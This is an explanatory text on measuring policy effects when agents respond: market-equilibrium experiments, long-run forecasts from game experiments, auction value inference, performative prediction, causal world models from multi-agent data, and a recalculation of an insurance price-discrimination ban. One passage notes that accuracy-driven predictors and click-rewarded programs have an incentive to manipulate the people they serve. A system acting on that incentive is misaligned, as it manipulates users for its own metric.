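In *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, Munro, Wager and Xu (2021) show what can be learned by randomizing individuals in a single large market. They assume that prices balance supply and demand, and that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment and on prices, so other people's treatments affect it only through prices.

In a made-up example of the method, an online platform has one client for every freelancer. At an hourly wage of p pounds, each client wants 60 − p hours of work and each freelancer offers p hours, so the wage settles at £30 and each freelancer earns £900. The platform then tests a reminder message that makes freelancers offer four more hours at any wage.

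| Who gets the message | Wage | Earnings with the message | Earnings without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £30 | – | £900 |
| A handful | £30 | £1,020 | £900 |
| Half | £29 | £957 | £841 |
| Everybody | £28 | £896 | – |

A trial on half the freelancers shows a gain of £116, which Munro and colleagues call the direct effect. Sending the message to everybody lowers earnings by £4. The difference is the indirect effect, which works through the wage:

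$$\text{total effect} \approx \tau_y - \frac{\partial y}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\tau_z}{\partial z/\partial p}$$

Here y is average earnings and z is excess demand, the hours clients want minus the hours freelancers offer. The message changes them by $\tau_y$ and $\tau_z$ at a fixed wage. In the trial on half the freelancers, $\tau_y$ is 116 and $\tau_z$ is −4. A wage one pound higher would lower excess demand by 2 hours and raise average earnings by £60, so the wage falls by £2 to offset the drop in excess demand. The total effect on average earnings is 116 − 60 · 2 = −4, as in the table. The formula is exact here because the curves are simple, but in general it is an approximation.

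An ordinary trial doesn't reveal the two responses to the wage, so the proposed design also adds a small random fee or bonus to each person's price. These average out to zero, so they don't change the going price in a large market, but they show how people respond to slightly different prices. Munro and colleagues prove that this design gives consistent estimates of both effects, with valid margins of error. An ordinary trial also estimates the direct effect correctly, but its usual margins of error are not exact because each treated person shifts the price that everybody else faces.

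One study tested estimators on a simulated freelance market. It also used data from a cash-transfer experiment in Mexico to look for a better way to choose which households to treat. The resulting rule led to higher estimated farm income, while average land use stayed the same as in the original trial.

The method measures small changes around one equilibrium, and its assumptions imply that a large market has only one equilibrium price. In the job market, where the firm's hiring probabilities play the role of the price, treating everybody might move the market to a different equilibrium, and small random changes would not reveal this.

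### Forecasting the long run from a short trial

Agents may also need time to adapt. If an advertising platform raises the minimum price in its auctions, its revenue may rise at first and then fall as advertisers change their bids or leave. A short experiment mostly measures the effect of a post-policy intervention, but the platform wants to know the effect after everyone has responded, which is closer to the effect of a pre-policy intervention.

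Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, forecast this later effect with two models. A behavioural model states how each type of player acts under given rules, and a temporal model states how the shares of the types change over time. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Guess the models' unknown numbers and the initial mix of types in each half of the experiment.
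2. Combine the two halves into a single population, and put all of it under the new rules and then all of it under the old ones.
3. Simulate how the mix changes up to the chosen date, and compute the revenue under each set of rules.
4. Repeat with many guesses, give more weight to those that fit the observed play, and take the difference in average revenue.

Besides a fixed list of types, this requires two assumptions. First, players don't choose their initial behaviour in anticipation of the rules they will get. Second, once we know the rules and the history of play, knowing how the experimenter divided up the players doesn't help us predict their behaviour. The second assumption fails if people play differently when the experimenter puts them with friends.

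Toulis and Parkes tried the method on a 1992 experiment in which forty people played one of two versions of a game with five actions per side. Each person played 240 rounds, in four periods. The researchers imagined that players paid a fee for each action and used the first three periods to forecast how the choice of version would affect fee revenue in the fourth.

One approach is to assume three types of player. The first picks actions at random. The second expects to face random players and chooses action a with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where u(a) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how consistently the player picks the best action. The third expects to face the second type. The players need not be in equilibrium.

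Over 25 random sets of fees, the average squared error was 0.045. Comparing the two groups in the third period gave 0.185, and comparing how much each group had changed since the first period gave 0.361. For one set of fees, the true effect was a gain of 5.4 cents, while the two simpler methods gave estimates of 5.1 and 16.4 cent losses.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. All 25 comparisons use the same forty people, and the "long run" was only one more period of play. The true effect also comes from the same two groups of twenty, so the test checks the forecast over time but not the extrapolation from half the players to all of them.

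### Inferring payoffs from play under the old rules

If we knew what agents wanted, we could solve the game again under any new rules. Their past choices give some information about what they want. Toulis and Parkes report that Athey, Levin and Seira (2011) used the bids in one type of timber auction to estimate what each tract was worth to the bidders, and then predicted the bids in another type.

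The inference is easiest to see with two bidders who each submit one sealed bid, where the higher bid wins and the winner pays it. Suppose the item is worth v to a bidder, and the rival bids less than b with probability G(b). A bid of b then earns (v − b)G(b) on average. If the bidder chose b to maximize this, then

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{g(b)}$$

where g is the slope of G. Suppose the records show bids spread evenly between £0 and £50. Then G(b)/g(b) = b, so each bidder values the item at twice the bid, and the values are spread evenly between £0 and £100.

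The seller now considers refusing bids below £50. If bidders kept bidding as before, nothing would sell. If they play the new equilibrium, those with values above £50 raise their bids, and average revenue rises from £33 to £42.

The larger figure depends on the assumption that the old bids were in equilibrium. If the bidders had instead been offering what the item was worth to them, their values would lie between £0 and £50 and the seller would sell nothing. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. The larger figure also depends on the assumptions that the new rules don't change the bidders' values and that the bidders will reach the new equilibrium, or a particular one if there are several.

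Data from play under the old rules may also leave some payoffs undetermined. In the job-market equilibrium where half of the hard-working applicants go to university, the hard-working are indifferent about going, so an observer who knows that a job is worth 5 can work out that university costs them exactly 1. The lazy stay away, which shows only that university costs them at least 1. Suppose the firm publicly commits to hiring only graduates. If university costs the lazy 2, everybody goes and the firm earns 1/2 per applicant. If it costs them 6, only the hard-working go and the firm earns 3/2. Both costs are consistent with the old records, so the firm can't use those records to predict which profit it would earn.

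### Predictions that change what they predict

Sometimes the new rule is itself a prediction made from data. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest makes more borrowers default. If it predicts a default rate θ, the actual rate is

$$m(\theta) = 0.1 + 0.5\,\theta$$

A lender that starts by predicting no defaults sees 10% of borrowers default. It updates its prediction to 10% and sees 15% default, then updates to 15% and sees 17.5%, with the rate continuing towards 20%. A prediction of 20% is correct, but only because making that prediction raises the default rate to 20%.

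Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. They call a rule stable if it is the best predictor for the data it produces, and optimal if no other rule would have a smaller error once people have responded to it. In the example, the average squared error is 0.1 + 0.3θ, so the stable prediction of 20% has an error of 0.16, while always predicting no defaults has an error of 0.10. Predicting no defaults is wrong about one borrower in ten, but it keeps interest low, so fewer people default and the outcomes are easier to predict.

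A stable rule is like a Nash equilibrium between the lender and its borrowers, and an optimal rule is like the commitment of a leader who anticipates the follower's response. Perdomo and colleagues proved, roughly, that repeated updating leads to a stable rule if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the prediction. If each point of predicted default added more than one point of actual default, the lender's predictions would climb until everybody defaulted.

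Minimizing prediction error is also a questionable goal when agents adapt. A lender that cares only about accuracy has an incentive to make its borrowers more predictable, much as a program rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change its user's opinions.

People may also deliberately change the features a decision rule uses, a problem called strategic classification. A firm that hires only graduates can lead everybody to go to university without making anyone more hard-working. Other rules might lead people to improve. Students who know that a test decides their grade may learn the material, or they may learn only how to pass the test.

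In the same year, John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed that finding a rule that makes people improve requires causal knowledge. Suppose employees with a certain certificate do better work. This could be because able people tend to get the certificate, or because studying for it makes people able. Rewarding the certificate improves the work only in the second case, so a method that could always find a rule that improves the work would also reveal which case holds. Records of who has a certificate and who works well can't in general reveal this, because both causal graphs can fit the same records. An employer who only wants to predict who will work well needs less causal knowledge, since a certificate can be good evidence of ability without causing it.

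### Learning from agents with hidden intentions

When the agents are computer programs, researchers can often vary their behaviour directly. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, uses this to learn how an environment works from recordings of several expert agents. This is difficult because the experts act on intentions that the recordings don't show. For example, a program that learns from watching traffic may learn to accelerate because the car beside it moves, when both should move because the light has turned green.

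Suppose two robots always step onto two plates at the same moment, and a door opens. No number of recordings will show which plate opens it. Ghosh therefore makes each agent act at random some of the time:

$$P^{\sigma}(a \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a)$$

where s is the state of the environment and ζ picks actions regardless of the state or of anybody's intentions. If σ is 0.2 and a random robot is equally likely to step or stay, each robot stays off its plate one time in ten. In 1,000 recordings, about 180 will then show only one robot on its plate, which is enough to tell the plates apart.

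From such data one can compute what happens when agent i takes an action, by averaging over what the others do:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid do(a^i_t), H) = \sum_{a^{-i}_t} P(s_{t+1} \mid a^i_t, a^{-i}_t, H)\;P(a^{-i}_t \mid H)$$

Here H is the history so far and $a^{-i}_t$ contains the other agents' actions. The formula assumes that hidden intentions affect the next state only through actions.

Ghosh reports results for three coordination tasks with two to four agents. With more randomness in the recordings, the method made fewer mistakes about the causal graph, and its error in predicting hostile policies it had never seen fell by up to a factor of a hundred. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also predicted better, but this was because more random data improved both. With the same data, a model without a graph did just as well. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part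 of the environment or when its layout was new, and using a wrong graph gave worse results than using none.

In terms of causal games, the method learns the parameter variables that govern the environment, but not how agents choose their policies. The last factor in the formula leaves the other agents' behaviour unchanged, so the formula describes a post-policy intervention and can't predict how those agents would respond if they knew about the intervention.

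### The insurance ban, recalculated

Hammond and colleagues used market data for most of the figures in their model of the ban on price discrimination between new and existing insurance customers. They calculated the £206 cost of a policy by subtracting a £25 profit from the £231 that insurers received on average. They set the share of customers willing to switch at 72%, the share who said in a survey that they actively search for new policies. They assumed that the first insurer has 60% of customers.

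In the graph, the customer's current insurer and willingness to switch are chance variables. Arrows run from the current insurer to both insurers' prices, but neither insurer can see whether the customer is willing to switch. The ban removes these two arrows. The Financial Conduct Authority expected the ban to reduce switching, raise prices for customers who switch, and lower them for those who stay.

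Before the ban, customers pay £244 to stay or £206 plus a switching cost of £38 to leave, so the mobile customers are indifferent. Hammond and colleagues list four outcomes, in which 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers switch. But an insurer whose mobile customers leave earns only 0.28 · £38 = £10.64 per existing customer. It could charge £243, keep them all and earn £37 per customer, so only the outcome in which nobody switches is an equilibrium. The study's finding that the ban reduces switching from 36% to 21.6% comes from averaging over these outcomes. It disappears when only the equilibrium is counted, because switching is then already zero before the ban and cannot fall further.

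After the ban, no pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium, including the reported £288 and £250. If no customers switch, each insurer can raise its price until it reaches £296, the most that customers will pay, or the point where its mobile customers would leave. The only pair at which neither can go higher is £296 for both. But the second insurer would then do better to charge £257 and attract the first one's mobile customers, which raises its profit from £36 to £42 per customer in the market. If some customers switch, the insurer losing them does better to cut its price and keep them.

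Hammond and colleagues assume that insurers don't randomize. Under that assumption, the game has no rational outcome after the ban, so the ban's effect is undefined.

If insurers may randomize their prices, an equilibrium exists, and we can put an upper limit on what customers gain without computing it. Neither insurer ever charges less than £206, because it would lose money on the customers who never leave. Each can therefore keep all its customers by charging £243. An insurer that is sure of this profit won't charge very little to attract the other's customers, so the other can safely charge more than £243. Following this reasoning to its end, we find that the two insurers together are sure of about £84 of the £90 of value that a policy creates. Customers therefore get at most about £6, compared with £52 before the ban.

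The study also reports that both insurers would charge £224 if the ban were combined with free switching. This is not an equilibrium either, since the first insurer would earn £10.80 per customer in the market at that price but £15.12 by charging £296 to those who never leave. The table compares the reported benefits with those in equilibrium.

| Rules | Customer's average benefit, as reported | Recalculated |
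|---|---|---|
| No ban, switching costs £38 | £52 | £52 |
| Ban only | £23.12 | At most about £6 |
| Free switching only | Not reported | About £47 |
| Ban and free switching | £72 | About £61 |

The reported changes are −£28.88 for the ban and +£20 for the ban with free switching. Even at the listed prices, the change for the ban should be −£28.80, because customers would get 0.6 · £8 + 0.4 · £46 = £23.20. Hammond and colleagues list the same prices and benefits in the journal version.

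After the correction, the ban alone still hurts customers, by more than the study reported, and the ban with free switching still helps them, but by about £9 instead of £20. The recalculation also shows that the combined effect of the two measures isn't the sum of their separate effects. Free switching alone lowers the average benefit, because an insurer that can no longer rely on the £38 cost to keep its mobile customers does better by charging the others more.

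The Authority did introduce the ban in January 2022, along with a rule that made it easier for customers to stop automatic renewal. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) studied what followed, using data from 16 home insurers with about 80% of the market. Before the ban, existing customers paid £95.38 more than new ones on average, compared with £38 in the model. The gap fell to £49.17, almost entirely because the average price for new customers rose from £176.64 to £222.36.

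Chan and colleagues found that the reform had no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices overall. In the model, the ban alone would have raised the average price by at least £46. The actual average price rose by about £12, while insurers' expected cost of claims rose by half. These results count against the model's forecast for a ban alone, but the model has only two insurers, and the actual reform also made switching easier.

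The ban applied to every insurer, so the evaluation had no untreated group to compare with. Chan and colleagues instead compared groups of policies whose prices had risen steeply with each year of loyalty to groups whose prices had not. The second kind needed to change little to comply, so it served as a rough control group. But an insurer that had never charged loyal customers more still competes with insurers that did. If those insurers raise their prices for new customers, it can raise its own, and the comparison would miss this part of the effect.
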